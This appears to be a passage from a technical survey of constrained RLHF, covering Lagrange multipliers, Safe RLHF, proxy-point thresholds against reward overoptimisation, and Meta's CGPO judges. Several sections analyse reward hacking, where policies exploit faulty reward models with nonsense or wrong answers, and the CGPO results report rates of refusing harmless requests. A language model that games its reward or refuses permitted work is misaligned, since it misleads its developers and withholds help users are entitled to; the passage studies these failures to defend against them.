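An equality constraint fixes the average reward at a target, and its multiplier can take either sign. In the example, a target of 0.6 gives a weight of 1.405 and a target of 0.2 gives −0.386. During training, the multiplier can start positive while the reward is below the target, then turn negative if the reward overshoots, which pushes the reward back down. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) used multipliers as the weights on several reward models and set the thresholds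 at the proxy points, which the next section covers.

Some implementations limit how large a multiplier can get. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), Moskovitz and colleagues kept theirs between −1 and 1 with tanh, a function that flattens out near its limits. The 2025 paper reports that tanh makes the multipliers react slowly and stay high for too long after the policy satisfies a constraint, and it replaces tanh with a hard cut-off at the same limits. Any such limit can make a threshold impossible to meet. In the two-answer example, a multiplier that can't exceed 1 leaves the second answer at 50%, however long training runs, unless the developer rescales the constrained reward.

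### The right fixed weights give the same policy

If a developer had known the value 1.405 in advance and used it as a fixed weight from the start, training would have ended at the same 40–60 split. This holds for KL-regularised problems in general, provided that some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition). The formula for the best policy depends on the multipliers' current values, not on how training reached them.

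Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use this fact directly. They leave the language model unchanged and look only for the multiplier on a harm cost. They sample answers to a small set of prompts, then use the formula to estimate the average cost that each multiplier would produce. A larger multiplier never raises this average, so a binary search finds the one that just meets the limit, which was 0.6 for Llama-3.2-3B. For each new prompt, they then sample several answers and keep the one whose helpfulness score minus 0.6 times its cost is highest.

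With a multiplier of 0, the chosen answers were highly harmful, and with 2.0 they lost helpfulness for little extra safety. Those ratings came from reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues had released. GPT-4o-mini, used as a second evaluator, rated the three settings almost the same. Chittepu and colleagues explain that GPT-4o-mini's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings were strongly correlated (0.73), whereas the reward and cost models' scores were nearly uncorrelated (0.13). This explanation is plausible, but the reward and cost models learned from data labelled under the same scheme as the data behind the calibrated scores, so some of their agreement with the calibration comes from that shared scheme.

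A multiplier fitted to one set of prompts may also be wrong for another. If users send more dangerous requests than the calibration set contained, the average cost can exceed the limit. Chittepu and colleagues suggest recalculating the multiplier on many random resamples of the prompts and using one of the higher values, although they don't analyse how well this works.

The equivalence with fixed weights shows that a multiplier provides little protection against reward hacking by itself. It only finds the weights that meet the developer's thresholds, so protection depends on which rewards and thresholds the developer chooses. In the two-answer example, if the second answer were gibberish that a faulty reward model scored as 1, the multiplier would still rise until the policy produced gibberish 60% of the time. With a fixed weight of 0.3, the policy would produce it only 33% of the time. A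 floor on a hackable reward can therefore do more harm than a small fixed weight, while a ceiling on the same reward would limit the damage.

### Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues, at Peking University, believed theirs was the first system to combine constrained reinforcement learning with RLHF. They started from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. Crowdworkers first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm such as hate speech and financial crime. They then ranked pairs of answers, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Separating the two questions made the workers agree more often. They agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

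Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a *cost model* on the harmlessness rankings. The cost model gives higher scores to more harmful answers. Rankings alone can't give the cost a meaningful zero, so they also fitted the cost model to the safe and unsafe labels. They treated each label as a comparison with an imaginary answer that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. Unsafe answers then tend to get positive costs and safe ones negative costs.

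Their ideal constraint was a cost of zero or less for every possible answer. Because reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that, they limited the average cost instead, to 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. An average lets very safe answers make up for harmful ones. Later methods use stronger constraints, which are discussed in a later section.

They updated the logarithm of the multiplier, which keeps it positive:

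$$\ln \mu_{k+1} = \ln \mu_k + \alpha\, \mu_k\, J_C,$$

where α is a step size and J_C is a moving average of how far the cost exceeds its limit. The extra factor of μ on the right has a side effect. For small steps, the multiplier changes by about αμ²J_C, so at 0.1 it moves about 100 times more slowly than at 1 for the same violation. A multiplier that has shrunk during a long safe period will be slow to respond if harmful answers return.

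After three rounds, the share of answers that crowdworkers marked as harmful had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human evaluators also preferred the final model, which gained 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness on the Elo scale, a rating system based on head-to-head comparisons. These gains come from the whole procedure, in which researchers also attacked the latest model in the second and third rounds and added the prompts that worked to the training data. This probably accounts for some of the improvement in safety.

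A separate test compared the learned multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than Safe RLHF when GPT-4 compared the answers. The test is good evidence that a learned multiplier saves a tedious search, but it doesn't show that a fixed weight couldn't produce the same policy. The best weight may lie between the values tested, and the claim that the right fixed weights give the same policy is about fully optimised policies, whereas real training runs stop early and depend on the path they took.

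The limit also applied only to the learned cost. The first round's cost model distinguished safe answers from unsafe ones with 95.6% accuracy, but the next two were only about 85% accurate. A policy could stay well under the limit and still give harmful answers that the cost model had misclassified.

### Why the multiplier can oscillate

In the two-answer example, the multiplier approached its final value smoothly because the steps were small and the policy adapted fully each time. With a step size of 10, the multiplier jumps from 0 to 3.31, drops to 0.21, climbs to 3.08, and ends up alternating between about 0.2 and 3.1. The second answer's probability then alternates between about 31% and 89%. These average exactly 60%, so the policy satisfies the constraint on average, but training never produces a policy near 60%.

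Real training also oscillates because the policy adapts only partly before the multiplier changes again. The multiplier keeps rising while the reward is below its floor, even if the policy is already moving in the right direction. By the time the reward reaches the floor, the multiplier is too high and the policy overshoots. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that a bad step in either the policy or the multiplier can make training diverge. For this reason, *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) calls Safe RLHF more complex and unstable than standard RLHF.

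Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small game in which one player adjusts x to raise the product xy and the other adjusts y to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both players take steps of size α at the same time, each step multiplies their distance from the solution by √(1 + α²), so they spiral outwards. With α = 0.1, they are about 145 times further away after 1,000 steps. The game exaggerates the danger for language models because it lacks the KL penalty that pulls the policy back towards a fixed point. But that penalty stabilises only the policy. The Lagrangian is still linear in each multiplier, and the usual proofs of convergence need curvature in both the policy and the multipliers.

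Standard theory for the basic method guarantees convergence only for an average over the whole run, but developers deploy the model from the last step. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) rules out averaging the parameters of a large model. Averaging the policies' output probabilities would be valid, but would require storing many copies of the model and picking one at random for each answer.

One way to avoid the problem is to stop learning the multiplier. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost is over its limit. The developer has to choose a large enough penalty but doesn't need to find the exact weight. In the two-answer example, any penalty above 1.405 holds the second answer at 60%, whereas a penalty of 1 leaves it at 50%. Kim and colleagues also avoid carrying a learned multiplier from one step to the next. At each step, they solve a small optimisation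 problem to find an update that improves every objective within the constraints. If the policy has already broken a constraint, they work only on satisfying it again. They report stable training on tasks such as robot walking, which are very different from training a language model.

### A correction that looks one step ahead

Li and colleagues keep the multiplier but update it using a prediction of the next constraint gap. In their language-model experiment, they replace the latest gap g_t with 2g_t − g_{t−1}. If the shortfall was 0.3 at the last step and is 0.2 now, the multiplier changes as if the shortfall were already 0.1. Its growth therefore slows before the policy reaches the floor, which reduces overshooting. Researchers call such methods *optimistic*.

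The full method predicts both the next policy and the next multipliers, then uses the predictions to make the actual updates. Li and colleagues prove that its last policy converges and that the distance to the solution shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step. They measure that distance as the KL divergence from the best policy plus the squared error in the multipliers. The proof assumes Slater's condition, bounded rewards, and a reference policy that gives every possible answer at least some minimum probability. It also assumes the algorithm can set the probability of each answer directly.

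For a neural network, the proof guarantees only that the last policy ends up in a region around the solution. This result needs further assumptions, including that small parameter changes cause only small policy changes. The size of the region depends on the errors in each update and on the minimum answer probability. That probability is extremely small for an answer of several hundred words, so the guarantee may be very loose in practice.

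In a toy problem with two answers, the basic method kept oscillating and the optimistic one converged. Li and colleagues then trained Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The optimistic method ended within the safety limit with competitive rewards, while the basic method's safety deteriorated. However, they had chosen large step sizes to make the basic method unstable. Their policy learning rate was about five times the one in Safe RLHF, and their multiplier step size was 0.5, compared with 0.01 to 0.04. The experiment shows that the correction helps when the steps are too large, but smaller steps might have helped just as much. They also used the same reward and cost models for training and evaluation, so the results can't show whether either policy had learned to exploit those models.

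### Solving for the multiplier offline

Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, avoid the interaction between policy and multiplier. They start with a fixed set of comparisons by two groups of people, and want to maximise the first group's reward while guaranteeing the second group a minimum. They fit a reward to each group's choices and then search only for the multiplier, using the formula to compute the best policy for each value they try. With a single constraint, this search is a convex problem in one variable, so it converges if the steps are small enough, and the final value of the multiplier can be used.

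After T steps, the second group's true average reward falls short of its floor by at most

$$\varepsilon + \frac{L R}{T+1},$$

where ε is the largest error in the second group's fitted reward, R is the largest multiplier the search allows, and L limits how quickly the average reward can change with the multiplier. In the two-answer example, L is 1/4. With R set to 4, the second term falls below 0.01 after 100 steps. The first term doesn't shrink however long the search runs, because it depends on the preference data.

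Latham and Moharrami also give a cautious version that raises the floor by ε before searching. The true average then meets the original floor with the probability the developer chose for the error bound, but the first group does somewhat worse. If the search can't find a policy that clears the raised floor, it stops and reports this.

These guarantees hold only under demanding conditions. Each true reward must be a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and answer, and the comparisons must be varied enough to identify the weights. The reference policy must be able to produce every answer, and the algorithm must calculate averages exactly, which is feasible for a short list of candidate answers but not for free-form text. The floor also needs a meaningful zero point, as in Safe RLHF. Latham and Moharrami point out that a floor on the improvement over the reference policy would not need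 one, although that is a different constraint.

One experiment applied the approach to about 74,000 prompts, each with two existing answers, so the policy only had to choose between them. This time safety was the reward to maximise, and helpfulness had to reach a floor set 70% of the way from the reference policy's score to the best attainable one. The average helpfulness score rose from −0.887 to −0.648, just short of the floor of −0.647, and the safety score rose from −1.900 to −1.603. On 7,000 test examples, helpfulness was −0.629, slightly above the floor.

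The theorems don't cover this run, which used a different step-size rule and averaged the multiplier over 1,000 steps. The fitted weights were also so large, with a norm of about 116, that the paper's main formula for ε returns its maximum of 232, which is not a useful bound when the helpfulness scores at issue differ by a few tenths. The scores come from the fitted rewards, so they don't show whether the chosen answers were actually safer or more helpful.

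## Does holding each reward at its useful limit prevent overoptimisation?

How well a constraint protects against overoptimisation depends on where the developer sets the threshold. In October 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues proposed setting it at the reward's proxy point, the value beyond which further increases in the reward go with worse true quality. Training is meant to raise each reward to that point and keep it there. They believed theirs was the first study of overoptimisation in a combination of rewards.

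### Finding the proxy points

Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of a conversation given the previous few. The conversations came from DailyDialog, a set of transcripts of everyday dialogue. Both rewards compared the model's reply with the one in the transcript. The first, METEOR, is a measure of translation quality that scores overlap in words, synonyms and phrasing. The second, the intent reward, is 1 if a classifier puts the two replies in the same category, such as questions or statements of information, and 0 otherwise.

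They measured "true" quality with six other automatic metrics instead of human ratings. SacreBLEU, BLEU and ROUGE-2 measure overlap with the transcript's reply, and the other three measure the variety and length of the model's replies. To get one evaluation score, they rescaled each metric to run from 0 to 1, averaged each group of three, and averaged the two results.

They trained GPT-2 with PPO on METEOR alone and on intent alone, with five random seeds for each and no KL penalty. In both cases the evaluation score rose with the reward at first and later fell. Each reward's value at the peak is its separate proxy point.

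Proxy points found by training on each reward separately can be misleading when the rewards are correlated. Suppose two rewards have values a and b, and true quality is 2a − a² + 4b − b², which reaches its maximum of 5 at a = 1 and b = 2. If training on either reward raises the other by the same amount, both runs follow the line a = b, along which quality is 6a − 2a² and peaks at 1.5. The first reward's proxy point is therefore above its best value of 1, because the rise in b is still improving quality, and the second's is below its best value of 2. A developer who used 1.5 for both thresholds would get a quality of 4.5.

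To find a joint proxy point, Moskovitz and colleagues pooled measurements from all ten runs. They had recorded both rewards and the evaluation score 20 times per run, which gave 200 data points. They fitted a degree-10 polynomial surface to these data, ignored regions with little data, and took the highest point that remained. This point, at 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR, differed from the separate proxy points. It is a prediction from the surface, and none of the runs had reached it.

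The surface kept its basic shape with only five measurements per run, which suggests the method can work with fewer evaluations. But a full polynomial of degree 10 in two variables has 66 coefficients, and 50 measurements can't determine them all, so the fitting procedure must have supplied some of that shape.

Moskovitz and colleagues attribute the difference between the joint and separate points to correlation between the rewards, but they tested only one pair and didn't vary how correlated the two were. The points would also differ if raising one reward changed how much the other was worth. Whatever the reason, thresholds set at the joint point gave better results in their later training runs than thresholds set at the separate points.

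### Floors, ceilings or exact targets

A proxy point can enter the training objective in several ways. Moskovitz and colleagues compared four of them with ordinary PPO.

| Method | What training maximises | Requirement for METEOR and intent |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Fixed weighted sum of both rewards, with a KL penalty | None |
| PPO-SAT | Closeness to the proxy points, with fixed weights | None beyond the objective |
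| μ-PPO | Closeness to the reference policy | At least the proxy point |
| All-PPO | Fixed weighted sum of both rewards, with a KL penalty | At most the proxy point |
| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the reference policy | Exactly the proxy point |

Even the ordinary PPO baseline had one adaptive weight, the KL coefficient, which rose when the divergence was above a target of 0.5 and fell when it was below, much as a multiplier would. Only the weights on METEOR and intent stayed fixed.

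PPO-SAT penalises the squared distance between each reward and its proxy point. Its pseudocode calculates this distance from individual rewards, not from their average. An intent reward can only be 0 or 1, so with a proxy point of 0.48, the squared distance is 0.27 for a reply with the right intent and 0.23 for one with the wrong intent. The penalty is therefore slightly smaller for the wrong intent.

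In μ-PPO and ξ-PPO, the task reward is the negative KL divergence from the original GPT-2. Moskovitz and colleagues borrow the reasoning from Gao and colleagues, who compared KL divergence to a resource that the policy uses up to gain reward. μ-PPO and ξ-PPO try to reach the proxy points with as little KL divergence as possible. Without the requirements on METEOR and intent, the best policy would be the original GPT-2.

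Once a reward meets its floor in μ-PPO, its multiplier falls and training stops pushing it up, but the reward may keep rising because training on the other reward raises it too. All-PPO's ceilings address this directly, but its objective is contradictory because it maximises the same two rewards it limits. ξ-PPO's exact targets avoid this contradiction and can still push a reward back down after it overshoots.

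The ability to push back comes from the range of the weights. For N constrained rewards, training uses the mixed advantage

$$A = \Big(N - \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\mu_i)\Big)A_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\mu_i)\,A_i,$$

where A₀ is the advantage for the task reward, Aᵢ is the advantage for constrained reward i, and f keeps each weight within limits. For μ-PPO, f is a sigmoid function, which gives weights between 0 and 1. For ξ-PPO, f is tanh, which gives weights between −1 and 1. If METEOR is below its target and has a weight of 0.6, while intent is above its target and has a weight of −0.3, closeness to GPT-2 gets a weight of 2 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.7. Training then raises METEOR, lowers intent and pulls the policy back towards GPT-2. In μ-PPO, the intent weight could fall only as far as zero.

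Tanh makes the weights slow to change near their limits, because its slope scales both the update to the raw multiplier and the resulting change in the weight. At a weight of 0.9 the slope is 0.19, so a given violation moves the weight only about 4% as far as it would at zero. Moskovitz and colleagues used little momentum in the multiplier updates to reduce this lag.

They also switched to detecting constraint violations from the rewards the policy had actually earned. Each reward has its own value function, which predicts future reward, but early in training these predictions were poor and could make a broken constraint look satisfied.

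### What the experiment found

Moskovitz and colleagues trained each method for 128,000 steps with five seeds. μ-PPO and ξ-PPO had the best evaluation scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. Finding the proxy points had taken ten runs, so to keep the comparison fair, they chose the fixed weights for PPO and PPO-SAT from ten trial runs of each method. They chose 0.5 for METEOR and 1 for intent.

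The constraints mostly worked as intended. Under ξ-PPO, both rewards ended close to their targets. Under μ-PPO, both reached their floors, but the intent reward kept rising past its proxy point. This may explain why μ-PPO did slightly worse than ξ-PPO. All-PPO kept both rewards below their ceilings but still did worse than the other two constrained methods.

All-PPO's multipliers swung widely during training, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to its contradictory objective. They add that oscillation tends to be worse when a threshold is in the middle of a reward's range, and that averaging over several runs can hide it. ξ-PPO's METEOR multiplier also oscillated, with long stable periods in between. A later section describes a 2026 test in which a Lagrangian method collapsed.

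Moskovitz and colleagues suspect that adjusting the weights and the policy together helped adaptive weights beat fixed ones. They note that fixing the weights at their ideal values from the start doesn't always lead training to the solution. But with a KL term in the objective, the right fixed weights define the same best policy, as the previous section explained, so ξ-PPO may just have found better weights than the ten trial runs did. They don't report an ordinary PPO run with the final weights and KL coefficient from a ξ-PPO run, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

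Moving ξ-PPO's thresholds away from the proxy points made the results worse. With thresholds 10% lower, the evaluation score rose faster at first, because the policy met its targets early and could then move back towards GPT-2, but the score levelled off at a lower value. With thresholds 10% higher, training put too little weight on staying close to GPT-2 and pushed the rewards beyond their useful range. METEOR ranged only from about 0.18 to 0.23 in the single-reward runs, so a 10% change is nearly half of that range. The test therefore shows that large threshold errors make the results worse, but it gives little evidence about small ones.

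Moskovitz and colleagues tuned PPO and ξ-PPO for the normal training time, then trained each for three times as long with three seeds. ξ-PPO held up better on average, but one of its three runs became unstable after about twice the normal training time. That run's METEOR score fell below the threshold, and its evaluation score also dropped.

### Searching for the thresholds in a single run

Ten preliminary runs are practical for GPT-2, where each run took 8 to 10 hours on one graphics processor, but not for a large model. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore tried to find the thresholds during a single run using Nelder–Mead, a search method that needs only the score at each point it tries.

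With two thresholds, the search keeps a triangle of three threshold pairs. ξ-PPO trains the policy until it reaches a pair, and the search records the evaluation score there. The search then replaces the worst pair with its reflection through the midpoint of the other two. Suppose the pairs, with intent first and METEOR second, are (0.44, 0.20), (0.46, 0.21) and (0.48, 0.21), and the first scored worst. The midpoint of the other two is (0.47, 0.21), so the search tries (0.50, 0.22) next. If that beats every pair so far, the search tries a pair twice as far from the midpoint, at (0.53, 0.23). If (0.50, 0.22) scores badly, the search tries a pair closer to the midpoint, and if that fails too, it shrinks the triangle towards the best pair.

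Pairs that combined a high METEOR target with a low intent target were often unreachable, so Moskovitz and colleagues started the search near GPT-2's original scores. If a pair had used up an eighth of the training budget, they took the policy's evaluation score at that point and moved on.

The search beat ordinary PPO while using 256,000 training steps. PPO and ξ-PPO each needed about 1.4 million, counting the ten preliminary runs. But Nelder–Mead only climbs from where it starts, so it can stop at a local optimum, a point better than its surroundings but not the best available. This happened in one of the searches the paper plots, while another reached the highest point of the fitted surface. The search also records a score only when the policy reaches a pair, so it can miss good policies along the way. In one run, the policy passed through a region with a high evaluation score that the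 search did not record.

Moskovitz and colleagues warn that the range of reachable thresholds was small, so the starting triangle may already have contained a decent pair of thresholds. They also repeated the test with BLEU as a third reward and gave PPO five extra tuning runs. The search again beat PPO, with a third of the total training steps. This result is less convincing because BLEU was already one of the six metrics in the evaluation score, and SacreBLEU, a standardised version of BLEU, was another. The third reward therefore almost directly measured a third of the "true" score.

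### What the evaluation score leaves out

Moskovitz and colleagues needed a case of overoptimisation to study, so they looked for metrics that would fall when training pushed METEOR or intent too far. This is a reasonable way to test whether constraints can stop a decline, but it builds the decline into the experiment. The six metrics also weren't chosen to imitate human judgement, so a higher evaluation score is weak evidence of better conversation.

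Their sample replies show this. In one conversation, a patient complains of a sore throat, a headache and weakness. PPO-SAT's reply, "What is your name? Moth Moth", had an evaluation score of 0.60. ξ-PPO's reply contained a question about the patient's condition, a question about whether they had a fever, and then the answer "No" to that question. It scored 0.70, the highest of the six trained models. In another conversation, someone has just been rejected by a university, and the transcript's reply simply expresses sympathy. μ-PPO's reply was a question about what they intended to do in college, followed by an unfinished sentence, and it tied for the top score of 0.66.

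Every method in the study also depends on the true objective, either to locate the proxy points or to choose the fixed weights. With human evaluators, people would have to rate a new batch of replies for each of the 200 measurements behind the fitted surface. A developer could also use those ratings to decide when to stop an ordinary training run. Wang and colleagues describe this kind of monitoring as a way to limit overoptimisation without changing the reward. Moskovitz and colleagues object that early stopping works poorly with several rewards because the rewards pass their proxy points at different times. That is true, but a developer can still keep the version of the model with the best overall rating. Constraints are worth the extra trouble only if they produce a better model than that version, not just a better one than a run that went on too long.

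Human ratings would also introduce errors. Gao and colleagues point out that labellers sometimes choose answers that only appear to match what they want. If a policy learned to produce such answers, the ratings would keep rising after true quality had started to fall, and the proxy point would be set too high.

### A re-test with a learned reward model

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* re-tested ξ-PPO on a larger model, as one of several methods it compared with its own. The researchers repeated the gold-model set-up from the first section, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama 3 as the gold model and proxies of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. They used each proxy to train Alpaca-7B, the chat model from the Safe RLHF experiments.

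They made three main changes to ξ-PPO. First, they replaced METEOR and intent with one learned reward model. Second, they ran PPO several times without a KL penalty, which gave slightly different proxy points, and used the most conservative one. Third, they replaced tanh with a hard cut-off, for the reasons given in the previous section.

The constraint held the proxy reward near its threshold, but the gold reward kept changing. Constrained training was also the least stable method the researchers tried, and its answers varied unpredictably in length. They concluded that the proxy reward alone may not be enough to show when overoptimisation begins. This is also a problem for the fitted surface and the Nelder–Mead search, because both assume that policies with the same component rewards have the same true quality.

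As in the original gold-model experiment, they attribute overoptimisation to answers unlike the reward model's training data. They trained each proxy model both to score the answers in that data and to predict their next token, so that it could flag tokens that would be very unlikely there. In three PPO runs, the proxy model agreed with the gold model on 72% to 76% of comparisons between answers without such tokens. Agreement fell to between 58% and 62% for answers that contained them, where guessing would give 50%. Their method, behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), assigns a very low value to these tokens and leaves the values of other tokens unchanged. It produced the highest gold rewards and did better than the other methods in comparisons with the original Alpaca-7B.

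The re-test gives good reason for caution about thresholds on learned rewards, but it provides little evidence about balancing several rewards. With only one constrained reward, the mixed advantage gives that reward a weight of w and closeness to the reference policy a weight of 1 − w. This is equivalent to ordinary training with a KL coefficient of (1 − w)/w, so a weight of 0.8 corresponds to a coefficient of 0.25. In this case, ξ-PPO only adjusts the KL penalty automatically. In theory, a single policy meets the target while staying as close as possible to the reference, and the gold reward should settle once training finds that policy. The continued changes in gold reward may therefore reflect unstable training as much as a badly chosen threshold.

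The researchers also ran a more realistic test, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model for training and GPT-4o as a stand-in for human evaluators. Alpaca-7B started with an Elo score of 1178. PPO reached 1182 halfway through training and then fell to 1164, while BSPO finished at 1254. This test didn't include ξ-PPO, so the only results for ξ-PPO come from automatic metrics and a gold reward model. Neither study used a recent language model.

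Even a perfectly placed threshold on an average reward allows some hacking. Suppose the reference policy gives an ordinary answer 90% of the time, a good answer 9% of the time and a nonsense answer 1% of the time. Their true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, but a faulty reward model scores them 1, 2 and 4. Under the formula for the best KL-regularised policy, average true reward starts at 1.08 and peaks at about 1.095, when the average proxy reward is 1.24, which is the exact proxy point. By then, the share of good answers has risen from 9% to 13%, but the share of nonsense has risen from 1% to 3.6%. A lower threshold would reduce both, so removing the nonsense without losing the good answers requires a check on each answer.

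## What changes when judges rule on each answer?

A judge that checks each answer can reject a nonsensical one even when the average score across answers is good. *The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024) introduces Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), a training method built for Meta around such checks. CGPO still uses reward models to score quality, but an answer that fails any judge's check loses its whole reward.

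The paper's examples show why a reward model needs this help. One reward model gave 4.75 to a maths solution ending in 15 and 4.59 to a solution ending in the correct answer, −15. It also gave 1.8 to a program that tests for perfect cubes against a faulty list and 0.96 to one that calculates the result. Xu and colleagues label the second program high quality, but it cubes the integer square root of the input instead of its cube root, so it rejects 27. Running the programs on a few numbers would have exposed the errors in both.

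### From verdicts to rewards

CGPO's stated goal is a policy that satisfies every constraint with probability 1 while keeping its KL divergence from the reference policy below a limit. This is stricter than Safe RLHF's limit on the average cost.

In each round, the policy writes one or more answers to every prompt in a batch, and every judge checks every answer. Answers that pass all the checks go into the positive group, and the rest go into the negative group. (The pseudocode joins the verdicts with "or", which would accept an answer that passed only one check, but the text is clear that one failure is enough to reject an answer.) An optimiser then updates the policy using the two groups and the reward model's scores.

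Raw scores have an arbitrary zero point, which can differ between prompts. CGPO therefore compares each answer y with a baseline answer ȳ to the same prompt, which comes from an existing dataset or from the reference policy:

$$R_{\mathrm{calib}}(x,y) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\bar y)\big).$$

This *calibrated reward* is the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer y to the baseline. It always lies between 0 and 1, which limits the benefit of extreme scores. An answer 3 points above the baseline gets 0.953 and one 6 points above gets 0.998, so the last 3 points add only 0.045.

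The judges' verdicts come in next. If Σ is the set of answers that satisfy every constraint, then

$$R_{\mathrm{cr}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_{\mathrm{calib}}(x,y) & \text{if } y \in \Sigma,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

One of CGPO's optimisers also multiplies the result by a factor that shrinks as the policy makes an answer more likely than the reference policy did:

$$\tilde R_{\mathrm{cr}}(x,y) = \max\left\{1 - \frac{\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)}{\mathrm{KL}_{\max}},\; 0\right\} R_{\mathrm{cr}}(x,y).$$

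An answer whose log ratio is half of KL_max keeps half its reward, and one whose log ratio is KL_max or more gets no reward, as if it had failed a check.

The previous section's last example shows the effect. In it, a faulty reward model scored an ordinary answer 1, a good answer 2 and a nonsense answer 4. Suppose the baseline is an ordinary answer and the judge recognises nonsense. The advantages below are the rewards minus their average at the start of training, when the KL factor is still 1.

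| Answer | Calibrated reward | Advantage without the judge | Reward after the judge | Advantage with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.50 | −0.03 | 0.50 | −0.02 |
| Good | 0.73 | +0.21 | 0.73 | +0.22 |
| Nonsense | 0.95 | +0.43 | 0 | −0.52 |

Without the judge, nonsense gets the strongest encouragement of the three. With the judge, it gets the strongest discouragement, and good answers keep theirs.

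### Three optimisers and no multiplier

As the table shows, *Calibrated regularized policy gradient* (CRPG) subtracts the batch's average reward from each answer's reward, then raises or lowers the answer's probability accordingly.

*Constrained online DPO* (CODPO) adapts direct preference optimisation, a method that makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. For each prompt, CODPO pairs the highest-scoring positive answer, as the preferred one, with the lowest-scoring negative answer, as the rejected one. Rejecting the lowest-scoring answer is an odd choice, because a reward hack is a bad answer with a *high* score. If the policy produces both a high-scoring hack and a low-scoring failure, CODPO rejects the failure and doesn't train against the hack.

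*Calibrated regularized reward ranking fine-tuning* (CRRAFT) discards answers that fail a check or exceed the KL limit. It then trains the policy to imitate the highest-scoring answer that remains, giving that answer more weight if its calibrated reward is high. If no answers remain, CRRAFT uses the baseline answer if it passes the checks and otherwise skips the prompt. It never directly trains the policy to make bad answers less likely.

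None of the three needs a Lagrange multiplier. A multiplier sets how much reward can make up for a violation, and in CGPO no amount can. A multiplier would also work badly with this constraint because no policy can comply more than 100% of the time, so the multiplier would rise after every violation and nothing would lower it. The reason Xu and colleagues give is that developers have fewer settings to tune without multipliers.

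The drawback of this simplicity is that all violations count the same. A program that passes nine of its ten tests gets the same zero as one that doesn't run. A compliant answer may also receive very little reward. If the reward model scores a correct solution 4 points below the baseline, its calibrated reward is 0.02, so training with CRPG could discourage it almost as strongly as a wrong one. CGPO guarantees that a correct answer ranks above a wrong one before the KL factor applies, but not that training reinforces the correct answer. A later section covers other ways of giving one reward precedence over another.

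### Separate rewards for separate tasks

CGPO sorts prompts into tasks and gives each task its own reward model, judges and training settings, instead of applying one weighted sum of rewards to every prompt. Xu and colleagues argue that a mix of 90% helpfulness and 10% harmlessness may suit ordinary questions but produce risky answers to dangerous ones. Maths prompts have an exact judge and benefit from exploration, so they get more answers per prompt and a looser KL limit than general chat.

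Each task then produces its own update g_l, and CGPO adds these together:

$$g = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \rho_l\, g_l.$$

The developer chooses the task weights ρ_l by hand. Separate prompts keep a harmlessness reward from scoring an answer about cooking, but all the updates change the same network. Training on dangerous prompts can still make the model refuse harmless ones, to a degree that depends on the task weights. CGPO therefore moves the weighting problem from rewards to tasks. Every task also has its own KL limit, batch size and answer count, which is hard to reconcile with Xu and colleagues' claim that the method needs no extensive tuning. They list automatic task weights as future work.

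### The experiment

Xu and colleagues started from the pretrained Llama 3.0 70B and trained it on five tasks: general chat, instruction following, maths and coding, engagement (getting users to like the answers), and safety (handling harmful requests). One helpfulness reward model covered the first three tasks, and engagement and safety each had their own.

The judges for exact tasks were simple rules. The maths judge compared the final answer with the known solution, the coding judge ran unit tests, and the instruction judge checked requests such as "answer in two paragraphs" by matching text. Language models judged the rest. Llama 3 70B compared factual claims with a reference answer, LlamaGuard2 looked for unsafe content, and a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model detected refusals of harmless requests. To reduce randomness, the system used whichever of the two possible verdicts the language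 model rated more probable, instead of sampling one.

After ordinary fine-tuning and a short warm-up with direct preference optimisation, PPO and each version of CGPO ran for 600 steps with the same batch size. The table gives the final scores as percentages. "Zero-shot" prompts contain only the programming task, and "four-shot" prompts add four worked examples.

| Test | Warm-up model | PPO | CRPG | CRRAFT | CODPO |
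|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (AlpacaEval-2) | 13.3 | 24.8 | 25.9 | 43.2 | 18.1 |
| Harder chat prompts (Arena-Hard) | 18.8 | 24.3 | 31.2 | 36.8 | 16.8 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 75 | 81 | 83 | 83 | 70 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 44 | 46 | 48 | 47 | 46 |
| Coding, zero-shot (HumanEval) | 15 | 0.6 | 76 | 70 | 57 |
| Coding, four-shot (HumanEval) | 70 | 66 | 71 | 68 | 67 |
| Coding, zero-shot (MBPP) | 51 | 0.2 | 63 | 57 | 51 |
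| Coding, four-shot (MBPP) | 57 | 62 | 62 | 58 | 55 |
| Unsafe answers (lower is better) | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Refusals of harmless requests (lower is better) | 16 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 24 |

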